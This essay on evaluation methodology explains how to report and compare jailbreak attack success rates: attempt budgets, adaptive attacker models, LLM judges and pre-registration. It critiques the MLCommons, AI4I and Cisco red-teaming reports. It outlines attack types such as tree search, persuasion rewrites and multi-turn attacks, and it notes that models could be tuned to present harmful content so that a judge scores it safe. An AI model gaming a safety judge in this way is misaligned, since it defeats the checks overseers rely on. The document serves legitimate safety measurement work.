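Storing the data is cheap, even for small evaluators who may worry that all this is too much work. The invented evaluation used about 13 million tokens, or roughly 50 megabytes of text at four characters per token. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, saved all 110,571 of the study's requests and responses. A complete log can also save money, because other people can repeat the analysis without paying for new calls.

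Paying people to edit a log costs far more than saving it automatically. If someone spent two minutes per attempt removing dangerous details, the 1,739 attempts would take about 58 hours. Secure storage for harmful answers and an outside review add to the cost. A small evaluator could reasonably save everything automatically, publish the short fields and edit the full log only when someone has a good reason to see it. Requiring every evaluator to publish an edited log would probably favour large companies and discourage independent testing.

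### False authority and tuning to the judge

A detailed declaration can make a weak test look rigorous, because readers may see the dated versions, settings and confidence intervals and assume that the conclusion is sound. For example, in a review of seven claims and assumptions from Sarkar's study, only one remained strongly supported. A repeatable result can also be wrong. The study found that the more consistent of two models from the developer Mistral was less accurate.

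The fear of false confidence is a better argument against rewarding complete forms than against filling them in. Sarkar found the problems without collecting new data because the records were detailed enough to show them. A badge for completing every field would invite the false confidence critics fear. Evaluators can reduce the risk by stating the main weakness next to the headline result. In the invented evaluation, they would state that human reviewers rejected 16 of the 46 successes the judge recorded.

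The other worry is that developers will tune their models to a judge they know. A model could learn to present harmful content so that the judge accepts it as safe, much as the harmless-looking text in Gao's experiment reversed judges' verdicts. MLCommons keeps its judge's configuration private for this reason. *JudgeArena* warns that an evaluator could also adjust a judge's settings until a favoured method looks best, and it supplies default settings for each benchmark to discourage this.

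How much evaluators reveal about a judge should depend on whether developers will face it again. For a single evaluation of a finished model, the developer can't use the information to change the result, so the evaluators should normally publish the judge in full. A public ranking that uses the same judge for every new model gives developers a strong reason to tune their models to it. Its organisers could keep the judge private during each round, publish a hash of its configuration at the start, and release the configuration when they replace the judge. People would still need to review a sample of the responses in every round, because developers can learn something about a private judge from the scores it gives their models.

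## How to assemble the declaration

Evaluators who leave the declaration until the end won't be able to recover some of its entries. For example, the thesis behind Nguyen and colleagues' study doesn't fully specify which candidate responses each judge received, so some of the disagreement between the judges may come from the selection of responses. A log from the run would have settled whether it does.

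### The order of work

The claim comes first, because it determines which entries matter. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol with six phases: goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting any data, the evaluators pre-register their plan by filing it in a repository that records the date. At the end of the sixth, they file the final report beside the plan and explain every departure from it.

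The invented evaluation makes a claim about how often one attacker model gets a harmful answer from the target within ten attempts, on goals of a certain kind. Carro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how precise the estimate has to be. The evaluators want a 95% interval no more than 14 percentage points wide, and 200 goals are enough for that whatever the rate is.

The protocol puts pilot tests after pre-registration, but an adaptive attack needs a different order because the evaluators must finish tuning the attacker before they can specify its final version in the plan. They first tune it on the 40 development goals, then register its instructions, the ten-attempt limit, the stopping rule, the judge's instructions and threshold, and the rules for retries and crashed goals. They can leave sensitive details out of the registered plan or keep the whole plan private.

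During the run, the software logs each call with its goal, attempt number, role, outcome, time and returned model version. When people make a decision that the software can't log, they write it down the same day. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft on documenting models and datasets, also recommends documenting the work as it happens.

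Afterwards, the evaluators reconcile goals with attempts and attempts with calls before they calculate the headline rate. They should also check that the calls in the provider's usage record from before the registration date match the tuning ledger. If there are thousands of extra calls, the evaluators may have run the test first and registered a plan that fitted the results. Carro and colleagues suggest registering publicly and inviting feedback as another safeguard, since reviewers may ask for changes that would be impossible after the run.

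For each departure from the plan, the report should state what changed, when, whether the evaluators had already seen results, and how the change affects the rate. The invented evaluation departed from its plan once. The evaluators had planned to lead with the judge's count, but after human reviewers rejected 16 of the 46 successes, they put the confirmed rate first. This is defensible, but they had already seen the results and the lower figure makes the target look safer, so they report both.

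There is still little evidence that pre-registration improves AI evaluations. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, had machine-learning researchers try a registration template on an example task and then interviewed them. Without the template, several might have produced biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data. Carro and colleagues apply their protocol to six cases, but five are studies other researchers had already finished and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows that registration changed a result. A registered plan also does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing, as a blog post on the template, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, acknowledges.

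Carro and colleagues argue that pre-registration mostly moves work earlier, and that evaluators can still explore if they label what they hadn't planned. They are replying to the common objections that it takes too much work and prevents exploration. They do advise against the full protocol for purely exploratory work, routine tests with settled methods and very short timelines. Outside evaluators with less than a week of access to a model have such a timeline, but they could still register a single page with the claim, the attempt limit, the stopping rule and the judge.

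### The completed declaration

The table gives the whole declaration for the invented evaluation. "Core" marks the fields readers need to interpret the success rate, and "repeat" marks the fields needed only to repeat or audit the run.

| Field | Entry | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often this attacker gets a harmful answer from this target within ten attempts, on goals of this kind | Core |
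| Dates | Plan registered on 1 June 2026; main run from 8 to 10 June | Core |
| Target | Name and dated version, on the developer's own service, with no fallback model | Core |
| Target's settings | Default temperature and reasoning effort on the test dates | Core |
| Output filter on the target | Unknown: the provider didn't answer the evaluators' question | Core |
| Goals | 200 harmful requests, none excluded; 40 others for tuning, with no near-duplicates | Core |
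| Text of the goals; full log | Withheld: developers could train on the goals, and the log contains harmful answers. Hashes published on 1 June (goals) and 12 June (log) | Repeat |
| Unit of attempt | One message and one reply, with one verdict; no parallel branches | Core |
| Limit and stopping rule | Ten attempts per goal; work on a goal ends at the first success according to the judge | Core |
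| Attempts used | 1,739: 199 on the 46 goals with a success and 1,540 on the other 154 | Core |
| Success by budget (judge's count) | 4.0% of goals within one attempt, 10.5% within three, 15.5% within five, 23.0% within ten | Core |
| Repeated-request baseline (judge's count) | 6.0% of goals (12 of 200) within ten attempts | Core |
| Source of the attacks | An attacker model, with its name and dated version, revises each attempt. Two engineers spent 30 hours tuning its instructions on this target | Core |
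| Attacker's information | The target's full replies on the same goal and the developer's published account of its defences; no judge scores | Core |
| Attacker's instructions and settings | Full text attached; temperature 1.0 | Repeat |
| Attacker failures | 64 refusals, none sent to the target; drift in 3 of the 100 attempts that people read | Core |
| Judge | Name and dated version, from a different developer; a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 is a success | Core |
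| Judge's instructions and settings | Full text attached; temperature 0; one verdict per response | Repeat |
| Human review | 30 of 46 successes confirmed; no missed successes in 500 responses to 50 other goals | Core |
| Success rate | 15.0% of goals after review (95% interval 10.7% to 20.6%); 23.0% according to the judge (17% to 29%) | Core |
| Target calls | 1,800: 1,739 answers and 61 failed calls, none of them a safety block | Core |
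| Other calls | 1,803 to the attacker and 1,739 to the judge, for a total of 5,342 with the target's; response caching off | Repeat |
| Tokens | About 11 million input and 2 million output | Repeat |
| Departures from the plan | One: the confirmed rate replaced the judge's count as the headline, after the review | Core |

The baseline shows that repetition alone explains few of the successes. Nobody reviewed the baseline's 12 successes, so they should be compared with the 46 successes the judge counted, not the 30 that were confirmed.

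### Where to draw the line

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. This aim is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much information is enough.

A more practical test of whether a field is core is to imagine a different entry in it, with the success rate unchanged, and ask whether readers should draw a different conclusion. A 15% success rate would suggest a weaker target if the limit had been three attempts instead of ten, and it would be more worrying if the attacker had never seen the target's replies, so both fields are core. A different random seed or message-length limit would seldom change the conclusion, though a team repeating the evaluation would want to know both.

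The judge's instructions are a harder case because their wording can change the verdicts. Readers of the invented declaration can do without the full text, because the human review measures how often those instructions led to errors. Without a human review, the full text would be core, as the only evidence of what the judge accepted.

Model calls are split between the two groups. Readers can interpret the 15% without knowing that the attacker made 1,803 calls, but they need the number of calls to the target and the reason for any retries, because those calls could conceal extra attempts. A limit on calls or tokens would also be core.

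Because the output filter is a core field and its entry is unknown, the claim covers only the service the evaluators tested, not the model alone. The withheld texts are not core fields, so withholding them mainly affects people who want to repeat or audit the run.

An evaluator with little time could publish the core fields alone and still give readers a rate they can interpret.

### Writing the headline

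A poor headline for the invented evaluation would be:

> The model blocks 77% of attacks.

The 77% is the share of *goals* for which the judge found no successful attack. Of the individual attacks, 97% failed, so that figure would have been easier for a developer to justify printing. The word "blocks" also implies that the target caused every failure, including those where the attacker drifted from its goal. The headline leaves out the ten attempts, the attacker's tuning and the source of the verdicts.

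A better version is:

> An attacker model tuned on this target got harmful answers from the developer's service on 30 of 200 goals (15%; 95% interval 11% to 21%), with up to ten attempts per goal. It revised its attempts based on the target's replies. A judge model accepted 46 successes, and human reviewers confirmed 30 of them.

This is long for a headline, but a shorter version can still state the three choices that affect the number most. In a chart or summary table, the label could be "15% of goals, up to 10 adaptive attempts, human-confirmed". Evaluators should put this label next to the number, because people copy numbers without the footnotes. The full report still needs the separate results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single indicator can hide how much compliance, the severity of the harm, the attacker's effort and the settings each contributed.

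### What existing formats cover

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an early case for explicit declarations, argues that regulation should require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests for dangerous abilities, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For existing models, developers would have to show that they had considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also be unable to do the dangerous ones, and that the testers had drawn out the model's full abilities.

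These are assumptions, not settings, so a developer could justify all three without stating an attempt budget. But the paper does point to a gap in the completed table, which gives a limit of ten attempts without explaining why ten is a reasonable stand-in for a real attacker's effort. One sentence of justification would help wherever the conclusion depends on such a choice. Barnett and Thiergart go much further, wanting development to stop if the justifications are inadequate, though they concede that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well. Evaluators can justify their choices in this way without accepting that policy.

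The PREP-Eval protocol is strongest on timing. Its planning checklists cover whether people or software will generate the attacks, what part AI will play in judging, and how much computing power and money are available. They don't include a limit on attempts per goal, so evaluators would have to add one.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people (the abstract gives ten). They then built a website for people reading evaluation results, which combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs. It covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, and the site shows readers what is missing without giving grades.

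The site checks whether results include the settings needed to rerun a test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting, though some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the site doesn't use. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of them.

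For ordinary tests, this check requires only the temperature and the maximum output length. The invented evaluation could pass it even if nobody disclosed that the attacker had ten attempts. For agents, the check also covers the test software, the plan and the limits, and the last two were missing from every agent result. Reuel and colleagues rely on linked pre-registrations to record decisions made before a run, but the field for such a link was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

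NIST's draft on models and datasets dates from July 2026. NIST took comments until mid-September and plans to submit the final version to the international standards process. The basic template for models requires only identifying information, so the evaluation field is optional. A more detailed default version recommends describing the evaluation methods, including which steps people performed and which were automatic. It has optional fields for results under adversarial conditions and for confidence intervals.

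The draft defines a model as its architecture and learned parameters, so the definition excludes filters around the model. Amironesei and Dunietz exclude complete systems because they consider the practice of documenting them less mature. Many safety evaluations test complete systems, and the invented one may have done so too.

| Format | Attempt budget | Adaptivity | Judge | Upstream calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
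| *Declare and Justify* | Missing | Partly: developers justify that testing drew out the model's abilities | Missing | Missing |
| *PREP-Eval* (planning phases) | No named field | Partly: source of the attacks | Partly: the role of AI and the scoring rules | Planned resources only |
| *Evaluation Cards* (rerun check and research view) | Limits for agents only | Not part of the check | Settings of a judge model, in the research view | Not part of the check |
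| NIST's documentation draft | No named field | No named field | Partly: human or automatic evaluation | No named field |

None of these formats replaces the four declarations, but the NIST draft is a convenient place for them. It lets anyone write a "profile", an extension that adds fields for a particular use and can make optional fields compulsory. A profile for attack evaluations could put the core fields under the existing evaluation heading, although tests of whole systems would still be outside the draft's scope. The declarations could also have a dedicated standard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write such a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reports on dangerous abilities, starting with chemical and biological tests.

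### Should software be able to read it?

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing documentation for both people and software. The case for a machine-readable version is strong once many evaluators publish declarations, because nobody could compare 102,000 results by hand. For a single report, the table written for people matters more.

A machine-readable declaration needs a schema, which is a file that lists the fields, marks the compulsory ones and defines what each may contain. A schema can reject a declaration that omits the stopping rule or marks an entry "withheld" without giving a reason. It can also make evaluators choose the unit of attempt from a list, so that "10" can't mean conversations in one report and search branches in another. Names also need to be standardised. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and had to build software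 to match such variants.

Adaptivity is harder to reduce to a list. The NIST draft allows free text in machine-readable fields, so evaluators could choose a category for the source of the attacks and describe the tuning in their own words.

Most schemas check one field at a time, but a short program can check fields against each other. For the invented evaluation, it could check that the number of attempts is consistent with the number of calls and that the registration date comes before the main run. Automatic comparisons of results need more caution. The *Evaluation Cards* site flags scores for the same test that differ by more than 5%, without allowing for sampling error. If two teams each drew 200 goals of the same kind, their scores could easily differ by more than that by chance.

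Filling in another form takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted such forms. So the evaluation software should write the counts, dates and settings from its own log, and people should add only the claim, the justifications and the departures. Every Eval Ever, the shared format that supplies the site's test results, already provides part of the infrastructure, with converters for three common evaluation frameworks.

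No schema can establish that the entries are true or that the evaluators declared every run. Software would accept a file whose judge was wrong about a third of the attempts it labelled successful, as long as the file contained the judge's name, version and threshold. Reuel and colleagues therefore treat their completeness score as a measure of whether the documentation is adequate, not whether the evaluation was rigorous.

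## How to check and compare published reports

Few published reports include a declaration like the one above, so readers have to collect the entries from the method section and appendices, and sometimes calculate them from the reported numbers. They can then work out whether two success rates are comparable.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues start from the statistical distinction between an estimand, the quantity someone wants to know, and an estimate, the number they calculate from data. An attack success rate is an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds on a certain kind of goal. To define that estimand, evaluators have to specify what counts as success, what population the goals come from, and what resources and information the attacker has.

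The paper gives two conditions for a sound comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the two estimands would answer the reader's question, and measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

A resampling experiment in the same paper shows how much two estimands with the same name can differ. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat and drew 49 responses to each request under each of about 50 settings. About 20% of single responses succeeded under almost every setting, except at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one successful response out of 49 rose with temperature.

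Raising the temperature made success less likely on many requests but gave a small chance of success to others that had practically none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for single responses, so the temperature matters very little to an attacker with one try. It matters a great deal to an attacker with 49 tries, because a request with a 2% chance per response has a 63% chance of at least one success over 49 responses.

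Running the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a sound comparison, since a developer may have trained one of them on the test items. A sound comparison also doesn't always require identical tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic language in Canada, where evaluators need different test items in English and French but one definition of toxicity.

Readers can check the two conditions in five steps, covering the goals, budget, attacker, judge and denominator. At each step, they may be able to correct a mismatch from the published data or calculate the largest and smallest effect it could have. If they can do neither, the mismatch rules out the comparison.

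### Matching the goals and the meaning of success

If both reports give results for each goal, readers can recalculate the rates using only the goals that appear in both. If the reports give results only by category, readers can at least give the categories equal weight in both. If the reports use different lists of goals and give only totals, readers can't compare the targets.

Some lists include goals that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had classed as political activities prohibited by OpenAI. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy clearly allowed. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* do something instead of asking it to do so. Readers can calculate how much such goals could change a reported rate. If 20 of the 200 goals in the invented evaluation were harmless, the confirmed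 rate on the other 180 would be between 5.6% (10 successes, if all 20 had been counted as successes) and 16.7% (30 successes, if none had).

The same problem affects comparisons between categories in a single report. A model may score worse on hate speech than on adult content because the hate-speech requests were harder to refuse. Evaluators rarely calibrate difficulty across categories.

Reports can also define success differently. If a report counts partial answers as successes, its rate is an upper limit on the rate for complete answers, since every complete answer also counts. If each definition counts some answers that the other excludes, the rates aren't comparable.

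### Matching the budget and the attacker

If a report gives the success rate at several attempt limits, readers can use the one that matches the limit in another report. If it gives only the final rate, they can still sometimes tell which target did worse, because extra attempts by the same attacker can't reduce the share of goals with a success. For example, if an attack succeeds on 30% of goals within three attempts against one target and on 23% within ten against another, the first target did worse despite facing fewer attempts. But if the rates are 15% within three attempts and 23% within ten, either target could have done worse under the same limit. Readers can't adjust for different limits if a report doesn't define an attempt.

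Evaluators can sometimes fix a mismatch by running more tests. In the comparison of 89% with 31%, the older attack had produced 500 successive versions of each prompt, but the researchers tested only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of those versions and counting the attack as successful if any of them works, which would give both methods the same number of chances.

A mismatch in adaptivity is harder to correct, because no formula converts the result of a fixed attack into the result of an attacker that learns. Readers usually can't compare the targets unless the one that faced the clearly stronger attacker still had the lower attack success rate. Even then, they need evidence that the attacker was stronger, such as results for both attackers on a third model.

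Readers also need to know how the evaluators combined results from several attacks. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeded, while Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If five attacks each succeed on two of ten goals, with no overlap, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

### Matching the judge and the denominator

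A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look safer. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the responses from each target are real successes and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. It follows that the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first target, but only 76% and 16% on the second.

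Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. The paper cites a study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which a rule-based judge counted attacks as successful on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack.

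If both reports do this, readers can correct single-attempt rates with the formula given earlier. If people reviewed only the successes, the confirmed rate is a lower limit on the true rate. Readers can't compare two reports if one neither identifies its judge nor measures the judge's errors.

A difference in denominators is often the easiest mismatch to correct, because readers need only the counts to convert a share of completed outputs into a share of all goals. A share of attempts is harder to convert, because several successes may belong to the same goal. In that case, the counts give only a lower and an upper limit for the share of goals, and these may be too far apart to be useful.

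### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested each of their eight models on 24 requests in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent each request in its original form and in versions rewritten with the attacks, always as a single message. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% under attack. This difference of 7.57 percentage points, called the Resilience Gap, is the benchmark's main measure.

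The report doesn't state how many responses the evaluators drew for each original request, but readers can infer it. With eight models and 24 requests per category, one response per request would give 192 responses per category. All 11 published rates match a whole number of unsafe responses out of 192. For example, the 1.56% for violent crimes is 3 of 192. The 11 counts add up to 234 unsafe responses out of 2,112, which matches the published 11.08%. The evaluators almost certainly drew one response per request, so the rates include the chance variation of a single draw. The rates under attack don't all match whole numbers out of 192, and the report doesn't give the number of responses behind them.

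The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three with at most 31 billion parameters, so the average for the other five must be close to zero, since (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21)/5 is about −0.5. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or may have recognised the attacks, or that the judge may have misread disguised answers, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanations are right.

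The 18.65% is a share of responses, so it describes the average attack. An attacker who can try all the attacks cares about the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. Readers can tell only from the published totals that this share is between 18.65% and 100%.

The judge causes the most serious problem. In calibration, it had a false-positive rate of 37.9% and missed 16.4% of unsafe responses. Readers can't use these error rates to correct the 18.65% measured under attack, because the false-positive rate is higher than that result and the correction would give an impossible true rate of about −42%.

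Maple and colleagues hope to reduce the effect by grading each model on its unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model. Division doesn't cancel out false positives, even when the judge makes them equally often on both models. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 2% for the reference and 6% for another model, and the judge catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 11.5% and 14.4%. The second model's true rate is three times the reference rate, which would be graded "Poor", but the measured ratio is about 1.3, which is graded "Good".

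The benchmark's reported gap fell from 19.8 points in the previous version to 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### The AI4I study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, using two types of attack on each model. In the tree search, an attacker model develops several lines of attack and keeps those that a scoring model rates highest. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once, without access to any response. An attack counted as a success only if it passed the scoring model and at least four of five judge models from different companies then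 confirmed it.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced disguises that don't adapt, such as encodings, which almost never worked (0.17% and 0.04%).

Franco calls the denominator "attempts", but one tree-search attempt is a complete search on one request and may include many responses. The pooled rate counts each request twice, once per attack. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must be between 8.8% and 16.4% for Fable 5.1, between 8.5% and 11.5% for Opus 4.8, and between 5.0% and 5.4% for Fable 5. Fable 5 has the lowest rate on this measure too, but the order of the other two is unknown because their ranges overlap.

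The mix of requests also affects the total, because larger categories count for more. Opus 4.8 did badly on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), where the Fable models were close to zero, while Fable 5.1 did badly on psychological manipulation (45.6%). Weighting all ten categories equally changes the tree-search rates to about 8.4% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for Fable 5.1, which reverses their order. Readers can make this correction because Franco publishes the rates by category.

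Many responses were empty: 9% for Opus 4.8, 44% for Fable 5 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats these as refusals to engage and also reports rates for the non-empty responses alone. Among non-empty responses, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). The report doesn't establish why the responses were empty, so readers can't separate safety blocks, which belong in the denominator, from technical faults. The three models also answered different sets of prompts, so these rates don't compare them on the same prompts, although the report describes the persuasion results as doing so.

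The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is otherwise fairly sound, because both faced the same attacker, scoring model and judges. Fable 5 had the lower rate whether the rule required one judge or all five. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if the rule requires only one or two judges, but better if it requires three or more.

The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by a similar factor, but the difference was far larger for persuasion. However, the persuasion attack gets one try with no feedback, so its success may depend especially on how well the attacker writes. Franco also describes the gap under tree search as "exactly zero" among non-empty responses, while his own results show rates of 12.1% and 9.7%. The report also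 gives two totals for successful tree searches against Fable 5, 477 and 393. Figures from an earlier panel of three judges may remain in the revised report. Franco acknowledges that running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would settle whether the decline is real.

The scoring model for the tree search changed too. The panel confirmed 94% of the successes that the scoring model flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 60% for Fable 5. The new scoring model may have been stricter. If so, it would also have missed more real successes, which the panel never saw.

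### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Each model received 2,006 single messages. In a separate test, an attacker adapted its messages over several turns, making 6,986 attacks across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

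The report's main claim is that single-turn results are a poor guide to multi-turn results. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, which Conley and Chang call a ninefold increase under multi-turn pressure. Multi-turn pressure explains that increase only if both tests used comparable goals. The report doesn't state that they did, and it sorts the two sets of attacks into different categories. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate fell from about 64% in the single-turn test to 29% in the multi-turn test. An attacker with more turns should seldom do that much worse on the same goals, so the single-turn prompts may have been harder to resist for other reasons, especially as Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates.

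Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would flag eight of the 15 models. The gap could be a useful warning sign, but it reflects the difference between two sets of prompts as well as the effect of extra turns.

The margins of error are probably too narrow, because Conley and Chang treat the 6,986 attacks as independent when they came from only 1,456 "conversations", about 4.8 in each. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate of 16.20%. If it faced an average number of attacks, its margin would be about 3.3 points with independent attacks, and about 7.3 points if attacks in the same conversation always had the same result.

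One of the report's comparisons is more reliable. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in what the report describes as an otherwise identical evaluation. Readers don't know who the attacker or judge was, but both were presumably the same in the two tests. The judge might still make different errors on the two kinds of response, but only a very large bias would produce a gap of about 45 points.

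### What the reports declare

| Report | Goals and success | Attempt budget | Adaptivity | Judge | Denominator | Upstream calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Partly: scoring rules and categories, but not the attack prompts | Partly: single messages, but not the number of responses to each | Declared: fixed attacks, tuned mainly on other models | Partly: stages and error rates, but not the models or instructions | Partly: responses, with no total for those under attack | Absent |
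| Franco | Partly: categories and voting rule, but not the full list of requests | Partly: search settings, but not the number of responses | Declared: attacker models and type of feedback | Partly: models and voting rule, but not the instructions or error rates | Declared: one per request and attack, with counts | Absent |
| Conley and Chang | Partly: categories, but no working definition of success | Partly: single messages, but no limit on turns | Partly: types of strategy, but not the attacker | Absent: the labelling method is "outside the scope" | Partly: numbers of attacks and conversations, but not how they relate | Absent |

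None of the three reports gives the number of requests to model services or explains how its software handled retries, so readers can't check whether a failed request gave the attacker an extra attempt.

Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which make their results look doubtful. The other two reports don't publish error rates, so their judges could be more or less accurate than Maple's.

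### Did Claude Opus become harder to attack?

Conley and Chang report a success rate of 16.20% for multi-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Franco reports 8.52% for tree search on Opus 4.8. Both attackers adapt, and the rate for the newer model is about half as high, so a reader might well conclude that Anthropic had made Opus much more resistant.

The comparison fails at the first step because the two reports use different goals and neither gives results for each goal. Comparing results by category doesn't help, because the reports categorize harm differently and Cisco's has only about five attacks per model in most categories.

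The budgets can't be matched either. Conley and Chang give no limit on turns, and Franco gives the search settings but not the number of responses the search drew. The attackers may also have differed greatly in skill. Franco used an open model with its refusals removed, while Cisco's attacker could be a person, a program or a model.

The difference in judging could account for almost the entire gap. In the tree search on Opus 4.8, Franco's panel confirmed 54.4% of the successes that the scoring model had flagged. The panel confirmed 667 successes, so the scoring model had flagged about 1,226, or 15.7% of the 7,826 requests. Many studies use a single judge. If Franco had used only the scoring model, he would have reported a rate almost equal to Cisco's 16.20%. Cisco's labelling may be stricter than that, but readers can't tell from its report.

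The different denominators add more uncertainty. Franco's rate is a share of requests, while Cisco's is a share of attacks, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each conversation covers one goal and Opus 4.6 faced an average number of attacks, the share of goals with at least one success could be anywhere from about 16% to 78%.

We therefore can't tell from the two reports whether Opus 4.8 is harder to attack than Opus 4.6, easier or about the same. Franco could find out by running his open-source testing software on Opus 4.6 with the same requests, attacker, scoring model and judges, as long as Anthropic still offers Opus 4.6.
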